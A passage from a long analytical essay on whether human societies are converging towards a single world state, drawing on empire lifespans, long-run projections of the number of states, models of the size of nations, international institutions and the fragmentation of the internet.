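Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, calculates that Tempus takes 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora takes 1,174, which makes Hora 1,973 times as fast. Simon put the figure at about 4,000 because he made a mistake in the last step of his calculation.

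By the same reasoning, a conqueror who takes over ten working provinces can build an empire much faster than one who must first organize thousands of villages. But Simon's parable gives more reason to expect the parts to last than the whole. Hora keeps her finished units when she is interrupted, and an empire that falls apart may leave working provinces behind. Simon assumes that a finished watch stays together, whereas theorists of planetary unity need to prove that a unified planet would.

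### Cells that can no longer live alone

Parts may stay together because they have lost the ability to live apart. Single cells have evolved into multicellular organisms at least 25 times, and in yeast, disabling one gene makes cells form clumps. A change this easy may also be easy to reverse. In one experiment, clumped yeast were 10 per cent less fit than single cells once conditions stopped favouring clumps.

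Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modelled two ways in which groups of cells could become harder to undo:

- **Costly independence:** cells acquire traits that help them in a group but harm them alone. In clumped yeast, for example, more cells kill themselves, which may help by keeping the clumps small enough for food to reach every cell. A cell living alone gains nothing by killing itself.
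- **Rarer reversal:** mutations that return cells to single life become less likely, for instance because the cells have lost a gene they would need.

Libby and colleagues tested the first ratchet by simulating populations that repeatedly grew to 100,000 cells and shrank to 100. Conditions favoured groups at first, then single cells. The longer the groups had evolved before the change, the longer they survived after it. In some runs, living alone became such a disadvantage that single cells never took over. The two ratchets also reinforced each other.

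These ratchets need time and suitable conditions. When Libby and colleagues raised the initial disadvantage of being in the wrong form from 10 to 50 per cent, the first ratchet made no difference in the period they simulated. Some organisms would do worse with a ratchet, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which lives as separate cells that gather into a slug when food runs out and later scatter as spores. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* describes another model, in which early mutations can lock cells into groups but mutations for faster growth or better survival favour a return to living as single cells.

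Countries can become dependent in a similar way. A country that gives up farming to make machine parts will go hungry if trade stops. But its people can learn to farm again from books or neighbours, while cells may never recover a lost gene. Countries can also depend on foreign suppliers without sharing a government with them, as Wright's trading villages did.

Culture may provide another ratchet. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that useful shared practices, such as irrigation, make groups stronger and larger, and that larger groups develop more such practices. It estimates that human groups have become about 100 million times larger over human evolution.

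Knowledge can disappear, as it did in Tasmania, but it often outlasts the state that produced it. Europeans kept using the Latin alphabet and studying Roman law long after the western Roman Empire fell. Accumulated culture can therefore make it easier to build another large state, even if it doesn't hold any particular one together.

### Lasting union and permanent union

Suppose a divided world has a 1 per cent chance of uniting in any year, and a united one has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking up. Periods of division then last 100 years on average and unions last 200, so the world is united two-thirds of the time. Merger is twice as likely as break-up, but the world keeps alternating between union and division. A union has only a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

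Union is permanent only if the chance of break-up is zero. Mathematicians call a state that can never be left an absorbing state. If union were permanent and the chance of merger were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a 95 per cent chance of uniting within 300 years. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other technology might make a singleton permanent.

A forecast of unity could be nearly right even if unity were not strictly permanent. If the yearly chance of break-up were 0.01 per cent, unions would last 10,000 years on average and the world would be united 99 per cent of the time. But a driven trend towards larger societies is not enough for this, because a high chance of merger does not imply a low chance of break-up.

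Even if a union would be permanent once formed, it might never form, because humanity could first enter a different absorbing state, one it can't leave. It could die out, or scatter so far through space that no government could ever reunite it. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Suppose the yearly chances are 0.2 per cent for permanent union, 0.1 per cent for extinction and 0.1 per cent for irreversible dispersal. One of the three will eventually happen, after 250 years on average, but the chance of it being union is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), or one half. Halving the chances of extinction and dispersal would raise this to two-thirds. Union would be certain only if neither alternative could happen first.

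### How long empires lasted

These rates are invented, but history gives some idea of how long large states last. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) covers 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median 210. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about 2,000 years, while the Third Reich lasted only a few years.

The lifetimes fit a pattern in which an empire's chance of ending in a given year doesn't depend on its age. For an average lifetime of 298 years, that chance is about 0.34 per cent. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that the risk for premodern states rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The two results conflict, but neither suggests that states generally become safer with age, as we would expect if their gains in scale were steadily locking in.

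The figures depend partly on what counts as the end of an empire. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but counts each Chinese dynasty separately, so a change of dynasty in China counts as an ending even if the country stays united. An empire may also end because a larger neighbour absorbs it, which increases the scale of government.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates large farming states and steppe nomads in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the simulation, other states annexed about 70 per cent of the farming states, and the rest collapsed from within.

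A world state would have no neighbours to conquer it. If conquest also caused 70 per cent of the endings in Ciliberti's data, and nothing else changed, removing it would raise the average lifetime from 298 years to about 990, which is still far from permanent.

Internal collapse might also become more likely. In Bennett's model, a state's warrior elite keeps growing after the state has stopped expanding. Eventually there are too many warriors for the available wealth, and a civil war splits the state. The largest empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, and all collapsed this way. Very large states did not last correspondingly longer than smaller ones.

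This is only suggestive, because Bennett built the civil wars into the model's rules, and an industrial economy can grow without more land. But the importance of internal weakness has other support. Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study by Scheffer and colleagues, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

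### The missing rivals

Rivals destroyed many states, but they also gave people a reason to cooperate. Wilson, Wright and Stewart all use competition between groups to explain at least part of the growth in scale. Such competition could even cause the final merger, if the last two powers fought and one won, leaving no rival society.

Waring and colleagues write that "the problem is we have only one patch", meaning that a planetary society would have only one environment and no others to compare itself with. If there were instead 200 valleys with different rules for using water, those that exhausted their wells would decline, and people elsewhere would copy the rules of those that prospered. Good rules could then spread even if nobody fully understood why they worked.

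Until the world unites, competition may favour rules that benefit one country but harm the world as a whole. A country can gain an advantage by burning cheap coal while the whole world suffers the warming. Waring and colleagues therefore expect competition between groups to work against global environmental cooperation. *Evolution of the polycrisis* also argues that global cooperation is likely to be less stable than cooperation at lower levels, because there is no outside group.

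Even with 200 countries, selection is slow. Waring and colleagues estimate that a country lasts about 250 years, so fewer than one is replaced each year. There are about 300 million companies, and they last less than 20 years on average, so at least 15 million disappear each year. Selection can therefore act much faster on companies, but it tends to favour those that acquire resources, whatever harm they do to others.

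Heylighen points out that a global society would not have to reproduce to count as a living thing, any more than a childless aunt does. But the aunt inherited working organs that selection had tested over many generations of ancestors who did reproduce. A planetary society would have no ancestors of its own kind to inherit such organs from.

### Can anything replace the rivals?

Competition within a planetary society might replace competition between states. In a world of many states, people can leave a badly run country or reform it by copying a better one, and its neighbours may overtake it. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would remove these corrections, but thinks a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. Stewart's proposed market in government would also let people choose among competing arrangements without a rival state.

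Competition among provinces could improve schools or local taxes, but it could also reward a province for dumping its waste in a shared river. A central authority would have to prevent that, and the competition would not test whether the authority itself worked well.

People might also use foresight to design good global institutions before they need them. Waring and colleagues accept that their argument may be too pessimistic because current models leave out foresight. They also note that stopping climate change requires much less cooperation than creating a superorganism, and that countries have already made global environmental agreements. But according to Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (1991), all knowledge that guides people's choices comes from earlier trial and error. If so, people can predict how a planetary government would behave only as far as it resembles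 governments they have already tried.

Outside threats are another possible replacement for competition between societies. An asteroid might give everyone a reason to cooperate, but it could not favour a well-run planetary society over a badly run one unless several such societies existed. Stewart expects life from Earth to meet other large living organizations in space, and perhaps to join them. Waring and colleagues agree that selection could work among societies that each controlled a planet, but they do not expect this in the foreseeable future. If the rival societies were independent colonies from Earth, humanity would no longer be united.

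Finally, the people of a planet could try different forms of union one after another. In the earlier example, periods of division last 100 years and unions last 200. If each new union had a one in ten chance of finding institutions that made it permanent, success would take ten attempts on average. The nine failed unions and ten periods of division would last 2,800 years in all. This would be selective retention without rivals, but humanity would have to survive every failure. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving that long.

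## Are independent states merging or multiplying?

Several researchers have extended trends in the history of states to estimate when one state might govern the whole planet. Their dates range from about 2200 to 5300. But the number of independent states has grown since 1945.

### Three thousand years of possible dates

In 1931, the sociologist Hornell Hart listed land empires that had each set a new record for size, and suggested that their areas followed a logistic curve, which is S-shaped because growth speeds up and then slows as it nears a ceiling. Such a curve never quite reaches its ceiling, so it gives no date for complete unity.

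The political scientist Rein Taagepera pointed out in *Size and duration of empires* (1978) that a list of records is also bound to rise. He instead measured the three largest empires at regular intervals from 3000 BC, mostly from maps in historical atlases. He fitted a logistic curve to the peaks, with all land outside Antarctica as the ceiling. On this curve, the three largest states would hold only about 75 per cent of that land by the year 3000, and a single world state would come later still.

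Others gave earlier or more definite dates. Marano assumed in 1973 that the largest empire grows by a constant percentage, and calculated that it would fill the Earth's land by 3500. Raoul Naroll, who studied historical empires, gave a world state an even chance by 2200. In 1967 he assumed, among other things, that some state would always be at least as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia, now the largest state, is about a quarter smaller.

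The anthropologist Robert Carneiro counted every independent political unit, down to single villages. In 1978 he projected that the number would fall to one around 2300. In 2005, his *From Autonomous Villages to the State* put the peak at about half a million units in 1500 BC, compared with 193 at the time of his lecture. If the number kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would reach one around 4350, so reaching one by 2300 would require a faster decline. Carneiro still called the trend "irresistible", but he now said that a world state would take hundreds or maybe thousands of years, if it came at all.

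The forecast based on the longest record gives one of the latest dates for a world state. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) used 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years. They found that political integration had risen at an increasing rate, following a quadratic curve, and concluded that a world state was likely by the year 5000.

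### What the curves count

A simple count of states treats Nauru, with about 12,000 people, as the equal of China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, therefore used an "effective number" that gives large states more weight:

*N* = *A*² / (*A*₁² + *A*₂² + *A*₃² + …)

*A* is the total land area, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, the effective number is 1/(0.45² + 0.29² + 0.21² + 0.05²), or 3.0. This means the land is as concentrated as if three equal states shared it.

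Over 5,000 years the effective number fell from close to a million to 24. The best-fitting curve is

*N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*)

where *t* is the year AD. It halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around 3800. Taagepera then replaced each state's area with its population and got a curve that reaches 1 around 4300. A state that ruled all the land would also rule all the people, so the two curves ought to reach 1 together. When he adjusted them to do so, they met around 4000.

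The population figures are much weaker evidence of a continuing trend. The effective number by population was about 5 around AD 100, largely because China held so many of the world's people. It fell to about 5 again after 1800, but had risen to 15 by 1995. People are therefore no more concentrated in a few states than they were 1,900 years ago. Land is more concentrated, partly because states claimed deserts, steppe and tundra where few people live. Taagepera noted that states can no longer grow this way, since they have divided up almost all the land outside Antarctica. Any state that sets a new size record will have to take territory from other states or merge with them.

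Taagepera returned to the question almost three decades later in a book with the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, and in a companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extended four trends from the same 5,000 years:

| Measure | Date at which it points to one state |
|---|---|
| Effective number of states, by area | 3700 |
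| Largest state's share of land | 4400 |
| Effective number of states, by population | 5000 |
| Largest state's share of population | 5300 |

Combining the measures gives a date of about the year 4600. In a review of the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch gives the exact projection as 4616, but four measures that disagree by 1,600 years can't justify a date that precise. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, but they think a world state is highly unlikely much before 3000 if the past is any guide.

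### From fewer states to more

The number of states fell in the nineteenth century and rose in the twentieth. Researchers can easily miss the fall if they rely on the standard list, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, which begins with 23 states in 1816. According to Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, the list undercounts early states because it required them to have diplomatic relations with Britain and France. It also left out many medium-sized states before 1920, and these omissions exclude whole regions.

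*States and their International Relations Since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) describes a list of 482 states that have existed at some time since 1816, up from 363 in the pair's first version. Only about 200 exist today, so more than half have disappeared. Some merged, as dozens of German states had by 1871. European empires conquered many more in Africa and Asia, including the Sikh Empire in Punjab and the Sokoto Caliphate in what is now Nigeria.

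After 1945 the colonial empires broke up, and the number of independent countries rose from 74 in 1946 to 192 in 1995, according to a count by the economists Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg. United Nations membership has grown from 51 founding members to 193, but this exaggerates the increase, because the founders excluded defeated countries such as Japan, and Switzerland chose not to join until 2002. On the other hand, the founding members included India, which was not yet independent, and Ukraine and Belarus, which were then part of the Soviet Union.

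The Soviet Union split into 15 countries in 1991. Yugoslavia broke up into six UN members and Kosovo, which most governments either recognize as independent or deal with as a separate authority. Mergers are much rarer. Examples include Tanganyika and Zanzibar in 1964, and the two Germanies and the two Yemens in 1990. No country has joined the UN since South Sudan in 2011, the longest pause in the organization's history.

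The stable parts that made Simon's watches quicker to build can also let a state break up more quickly. The Soviet Union split along the borders of its republics, each of which already had its own government. Carneiro described the same weakness in Coosa, a sixteenth-century chiefdom in what is now the US state of Georgia. Its paramount chief had left conquered chiefs in office because that was convenient, and one of them later stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, a chief in Virginia, reduced this danger by replacing the local chiefs with his brothers and sons.

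### Has the long trend reversed?

By Taagepera's measure, the effective number of states by area rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 19 in 1990 and 24 in 1995. His 5,000-year trend gives about 29 for 1995, so land was still slightly more concentrated than the trend implied, even after the colonial empires and the Soviet Union had gone. At the British Empire's height, land had been far more concentrated than the trend implied, and the empire's end brought the world back towards the trend.

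The population curve gives about 6 for 1995, but the actual figure was 15, so the world, measured by population, was much more divided than the trend implied.

The period since 1945 is also too short to refute curves that change so slowly. The area curve falls by only 14 per cent in 80 years, while actual values have often been several times higher or lower than the curve. For the same reason, even if the curve fits the past well, it is almost no help in predicting whether states will merge or split in the next century.

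To know whether the trend will continue, we need to know what caused it. Taagepera suggested that faster communication played a large part. Before 700 BC no empire exceeded about 1.3 million square kilometres, which corresponds to a reach of about 650 kilometres from the centre, or about a week's ride. The Persians then built an empire four times as large, with relay stations for messengers and governors whom the king could dismiss. In the nineteenth century the telegraph cut the time for a message to cross the world from months to hours.

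If slow messages had been the only limit on size, the telegraph should have made the colonial empires more secure. Instead, most of them broke up within about a century of its arrival. Taagepera attributed the extent of European conquest to a lead in technology that Europeans lost as the technology spread. Better communication may make a huge state easier to run without making its subjects willing to stay in it.

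Carneiro gave more weight to war, and asked why it produced states in some places but not others. According to Carneiro, the Kuikuru of the Amazon grew more food per unit of land or labour than the Incas, but they lived in an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca empire had some ten million. In the Amazon, defeated villagers could move away and clear another patch of forest. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the defeated had nowhere to go and had to submit to the victors. Stronger villages became chiefdoms and then kingdoms.

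As in the Peruvian valleys, a defeated people now has no empty farmland to settle anywhere on the planet. Yet wars no longer produce ever larger states. Gleditsch attributes this to a change in international norms. Governments once accepted conquest as a way to gain territory, but since 1945 they have generally treated existing borders as protected. He observes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

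Russia's war against Ukraine seriously challenges that norm, since Russia claims to have annexed five Ukrainian regions. But the land it occupies, about a fifth of Ukraine, adds less than 1 per cent to Russia's area. If conquest produced most of the long trend, extending the curve to the year 4000 assumes either that conquest will return or that states will merge voluntarily instead. Carneiro doubted that they would, claiming that societies "never voluntarily give up their sovereignty". East Germany did so in 1990, but such cases are few.

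### How trade can multiply countries

Wright expected trade to draw nations towards shared government. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore reached almost the opposite conclusion in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997).

They began with the advantages and disadvantages of size. A large country spreads the cost of courts, embassies and an army over more taxpayers. But its people also differ more in language, religion and politics, so more of them live under policies they dislike. The best size for a country depends on how the savings compare with this discontent.

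In the simplest version of the model, people are spread evenly along a line. Distance along it stands for differences in outlook as well as for geography. Countries of equal size divide the line, each with its government in the middle. People on a border may choose which country to join, and a country can be created or abolished only if a majority in every country affected agrees. The stable number of countries is then

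*N* = √(*h* / 2*k*)

Here *h* is the loss a person would suffer from living the whole length of the line away from the government, and *k* is the cost of one government divided by the total population. If *N* is not a whole number, the actual number of countries must be a nearby whole number.

For example, suppose a million people live along 1,000 kilometres of coast. A government costs $100 million a year however many people it serves, so *k* is $100. Each kilometre between a person and the capital costs that person $20 a year in unsuitable policies, so *h* is $20,000. The formula gives √(20,000/200), or ten countries. Each has 100,000 people, who pay $1,000 a year in tax. Those on a border live 50 kilometres from their capital and lose another $1,000 from unsuitable policies. With five countries, tax would fall to $500, but people on the borders would lose $2,000 from unsuitable policies.

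Trade changes the result because it affects how much people lose by living in a small country. Suppose the countries close their borders to goods. A potter in a country of 100,000 then has fewer customers and suppliers than one in a country of 200,000. For simplicity, assume this costs everyone a further $300 a year for each country on the coast. Each additional country now costs each person $400 a year instead of $100, and the formula gives √(20,000/800), or five countries. If the countries later remove their trade barriers, the number rises to ten, so in this example economic integration doubles the number of countries.

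Ten countries is the best number for people on the borders, but a smaller number would be better on average. Someone who already lives beside the capital gains nothing from having more countries and still pays the higher tax. The number that minimizes the average cost is √(*h*/4*k*), or about seven. Alesina and Spolaore therefore argued that democracy tends to produce too many countries, while dictators who can ignore people in distant regions will produce fewer.

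Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the theory against history in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (2000). They found that a country benefits less economically from being large when it is open to trade, as the theory requires. The timing of independence also fits the theory. Few countries became independent between the world wars, when trade barriers were high, and many did after 1945, when world trade was growing fast.

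Timing alone can't show that trade caused the increase. The Second World War had weakened the European empires, and colonized peoples had reasons to want independence that had nothing to do with export markets. Many of the new countries in Africa and Asia restricted imports soon after independence, which is hard to explain if access to foreign markets made independence worthwhile. Trade is probably a better explanation of how small countries survive than of why they were created. Singapore, which separated from Malaysia in 1965, could hardly have grown rich by selling only to its own two million people.

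The model also implies that states could start to merge if countries closed themselves to trade. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 2025, but that is too recent to test this prediction. War could also lead states to merge, because a large country can spread the cost of an army over more people. So far, threatened countries have usually chosen alliances over mergers, as Finland and Sweden did when they joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

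### Authority above the state

A count of states could miss some kinds of unification. Two hundred governments may remain separate while treaties and international courts take over more of their decisions. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that decolonization has partly hidden the long trend towards larger political units. It cites the growth of international organizations and the increasing size of successive leading powers, from the Netherlands to Britain to the United States. The size of these powers is weak evidence of unification, since a leading power can grow while the countries it leads remain independent.

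The European Union is the best example of authority moving upwards. Its law takes precedence over the national laws of its 27 members, and its Court of Justice can fine governments that disobey. Ministers decide many questions by majority vote, so a rule can bind a country that opposed it. Since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, 21 members have shared a currency. The member states created all of this through voluntary agreements, which counts against Carneiro's claim that societies never give up sovereignty willingly.

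But the EU has no army of its own, and its regular budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' combined income, whereas the US federal government spends more than 20 per cent of national income. EU members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020 after a 2016 vote and long negotiations. When eleven states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them. Even the EU therefore falls well short of a singleton for Europe by Bostrom's definition.

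Worldwide bodies are much weaker than the EU, and several have recently lost some of their power. The World Trade Organization's highest court has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. That month President Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN's main climate treaty. The UN cut more than 2,500 posts from its 2026 budget, and its secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of imminent financial collapse because members had not paid their dues.

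These events don't amount to a general retreat from international agreements, since most countries have stayed in the bodies that the United States left. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics, though without the United States. A treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026, after more than 60 countries ratified it. Some members of the World Trade Organization have set up a substitute system for appeals among themselves.

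The withdrawals show that much of this authority depends on members' continued consent. A treaty can bind a country for decades, but a new government may be able to withdraw with a year's notice. The growth of international bodies is therefore poor evidence that states have given up power permanently, especially when the most powerful members find it easiest to leave.

Countries can also separate from some neighbors while uniting with others. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left West Africa's 15-member economic bloc in January 2025. They had already formed a confederation, with plans for a joint military force and a shared passport.

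## Is the internet becoming one network or many?

A global brain can span many states, but only if the people in them can reach one another. Heylighen expects useful links to grow stronger as people use them, which can't happen if someone cuts them first.

By simple measures, the network is still growing. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet, up from 74 per cent in 2025. Brodsky (2026) puts the capacity of the links between countries at 2,259 terabits per second, 23 per cent more than the 1,835 reported a year earlier (Brodsky 2025). Traffic has grown at a similar rate.

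Another 2 billion people are offline. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. Most people who are offline could get a signal. Since 97 per cent of humanity lives within reach of a 3G or better mobile network, at least 21 per cent, or about 1.7 billion people, have coverage but don't use the internet. Cost is one obstacle. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 per cent of average income, compared with 1.2 per cent worldwide.

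### How a message can fail to arrive

Suppose a vet in Kenya discovers that a cheap drug cures a cattle disease and posts the result online. A vet in Iran who needs it might never see it. Her network may have no working route to his, or her government may block the site. He may have posted in a private group on an app she doesn't use. Or the post may be in Swahili, or too far down her search results.

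*Internet Fragmentation*, a World Economic Forum paper by Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), sorts fragmentation into three types. Technical fragmentation stops systems from exchanging data or makes them work differently in different places. Governmental fragmentation consists of policies that prevent people from creating, sharing or reaching information, and commercial fragmentation of business practices that do the same. The paper excludes language and culture as mere "sources of difference". But a global brain depends on people noticing and understanding messages as well as receiving them, so language and attention matter here too.

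The technical layer has held together, though with some clumsy workarounds. The internet's original addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people now online. Engineers designed a much larger system, but devices that use only the old one can't connect directly to devices that use only the new one, so many networks run both or make many devices share one address. A rival to the root, the master directory behind website names, would do more damage because the same web address could then lead to different sites in different countries. Drake and colleagues listed this as a possibility in 2016, but no rival has displaced the shared root since.

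Companies divide the network when they keep users and their posts inside a "walled garden" or show a film only in certain countries. Some separation is useful, such as the firewall a hospital uses to protect patients' records.

### More barriers since 2016

Drake and colleagues saw pressure towards separate national internets, but also pressure against them. Governments have since cut connections more often. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights organization Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) count at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocks on single platforms. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 continued into 2026. Satellite services can keep people online during a blackout, but authorities cut these services off 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

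Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, scores countries' internet freedom out of 100. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row, worsening in 16 of 38 countries and improving in eight. The United States scored 73. Iran fell from 13 to 9, level with China and Myanmar, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda (2026). *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries rated free. That share may be too low, because Freedom House dropped 34 countries from the 2026 edition.

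These scores measure freedom, which is related to connection but distinct from it. For example, police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. This was an attack on free speech, but it didn't cut any internet links between the United States and other countries.

Democracies have added barriers of their own. In December 2025 Australia banned children under 16 from the main social media platforms. The platforms had deleted about 5 million accounts by March, but in one early survey 85 per cent of under-16s said they still used social media.

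### Iran, Russia and China

Iran's government shut down almost the whole internet for 20 days in January 2026, while it killed thousands of people during mass protests. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government cut off most of the population for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. By May, phone companies were selling customers who agreed to surveillance "Internet Pro" packages, which gave access to the global internet at five times the usual price.

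Russia is trying to replace foreign services as well as block them. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) traces the sharp rise in blocking since 2022 to an earlier change, in which the state centralized its control over internet traffic. The system works roughly as follows:

1. Internet providers install equipment that lets the national regulator, Roskomnadzor, inspect and filter traffic directly.
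2. Roskomnadzor blocks or slows foreign services. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025.
3. The state promotes domestic substitutes, such as the social network VK and a state-owned messenger called Max.
4. During a shutdown, providers must keep an official list of approved services running, including VK, Max and state media.
5. The authorities close the detours. Many Russians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise traffic and send it through another country. In March 2026 the government reportedly told providers to bar people who use them.

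When Russian authorities cut mobile internet around Victory Day in May 2026, people reported that they couldn't reach even approved sites. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links Russia's shutdowns in 2025 to alleged drone threats and major political events.

China has the most established filtering system, yet Rosson and Anthonio count only two shutdowns there in 2025, compared with 65 in India. A government that filters foreign traffic all the time has less need to switch the network off. China blocks Google, Facebook and Wikipedia, and most people use Chinese services such as Baidu and WeChat instead. Wikipedia was Heylighen's main human example of strangers thinking together, and more than a sixth of the world's internet users can't normally open it. In August 2025, the filters also disrupted most encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world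 for about 74 minutes. According to TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* (2025), China is helping Pakistan build a similar firewall.

### One set of protocols, many borders

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thinks "fragmentation" is the wrong word for this. In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, a summary of his 2017 book, he points out that the internet has always been a federation of separate networks, each free to choose what it lets in. They form one internet because they use the same protocols, the rules for formatting, addressing and routing data. A country that adopted incompatible protocols would lose contact with everyone else, so Mueller expects such attempts to keep failing.

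Mueller calls the real conflict "alignment", the attempt to make a global network fit national borders. Governments do this when they filter content, require companies to store data locally or favour domestic suppliers. He counts Germany, Britain and the United States among these governments, and thinks alignment destroys much of the internet's value.

Events since 2017 support Mueller's view of the protocols. Iran could sell access to the global internet during its blackout because its network still used the same protocols as everyone else's. Shared protocols also make isolation easier to reverse. Bangladesh's government used to cut the internet during protests. After an uprising removed the prime minister, the country has just had its first shutdown-free year since 2016.

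But compatible equipment doesn't help people whose governments block their messages. For a global brain, alignment is the more serious problem, and it has grown worse. The Internet Governance Project's *IGP Year in Review 2025* (2025), from Mueller's research group, describes a continuing shift towards state control over networks, software and expression, though the group remains optimistic about governance without states. Mueller had hoped that internet users might form a political community of their own and take over some of states' authority over communication, but so far states have mostly increased their control.

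### National AI

Governments now also use technology to put pressure on other countries. The Internet Society's *What Does Internet Fragmentation Look Like?* describes governments moving from defending their own digital borders to projecting power abroad through sanctions, sabotage and selective investment. Tech Policy Press' *How the Internet Can Survive an Era of Rivalry and Fragmentation* lists export controls and industrial policy among the forces now shaping technology.

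AI is dividing along national lines, but unevenly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, where AI services open to the public must satisfy the government's content rules. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 because of how it handled personal data. Other national rules change what a service must do. India, for example, has required prominent labels on AI-generated content since February 2026.

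AI models cross borders more easily than chips or online services. Anyone can download the leading Chinese open models and run them in Nairobi or Chicago. If AI systems become part of a global brain, as Wright expects, models with different origins would give it useful variety. But government censorship of a model adds no new point of view, and users may not realize that a subject is missing.

### Specialized regions and severed links

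A brain has specialized regions, so a global brain could have them too. The economist Eli Noam, whom Drake and colleagues quote, welcomes a future of several different internets, with companies connecting them. Whether a division does serious harm depends on whether useful information can still pass between the networks.

Information can usually cross between languages. Suppose 300 Finnish farmers read about a better way to store grain, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of passing it on to a Spanish-language forum. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. The same reasoning applies to specialist communities and rival apps, as long as people can use more than one and copy things between them. A global brain could tolerate all these divisions, and might even need some of them to keep its members from all thinking alike.

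Censorship is harder to get around because it can close every route at once. If the government deletes posts about a subject wherever they appear, having 300 possible messengers helps much less. Routing all traffic through a single gateway makes censorship easier, and in July 2025 Kyrgyzstan ordered all internet providers to send their international traffic through one state-run company. Censors also tend to cut links because people find them useful, for instance to organize a protest, whereas Heylighen's network learns by strengthening useful links.

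The damage can spread far beyond one country. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private online group about patients with a SARS-like disease, later named Covid-19. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Detecting a new epidemic early is something a global brain ought to do well. China's scientists still publish in international journals, so the country is far from cut off. But a network that carries scientific papers can still fail in an emergency if the authorities suppress warnings.

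### How to measure integration

Growth in cross-border traffic doesn't by itself show whether the internet is becoming more integrated, because domestic traffic may be growing faster. If 20 per cent of all traffic crosses a border, and that part grows by 23 per cent a year while domestic traffic grows by 30 per cent, cross-border traffic more than doubles in four years but its share falls to 17 per cent. The share can also mislead, because a company may send a film abroad once, store a copy there and show it to a million people, whose viewing then counts as domestic traffic. Counts of internet shutdowns have a similar problem, because an afternoon's shutdown in one town can count the same as Iran's 88-day shutdown.

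A better measure would be the chance that two people picked at random from anywhere on Earth could exchange a given piece of information online. If nothing were blocked, this would be the chance that both use the internet, which would have risen from 55 per cent (0.74²) in 2025 to 58 per cent (0.76²) in 2026. If a country with a sixth of all users then cut itself off completely, the figure would fall to 42 per cent, undoing many years of such gains. Iran's blackout was terrible for Iranians, but it cut only about 2 per cent of the possible connections between users, because Iran has about 1 per cent of the world's users.

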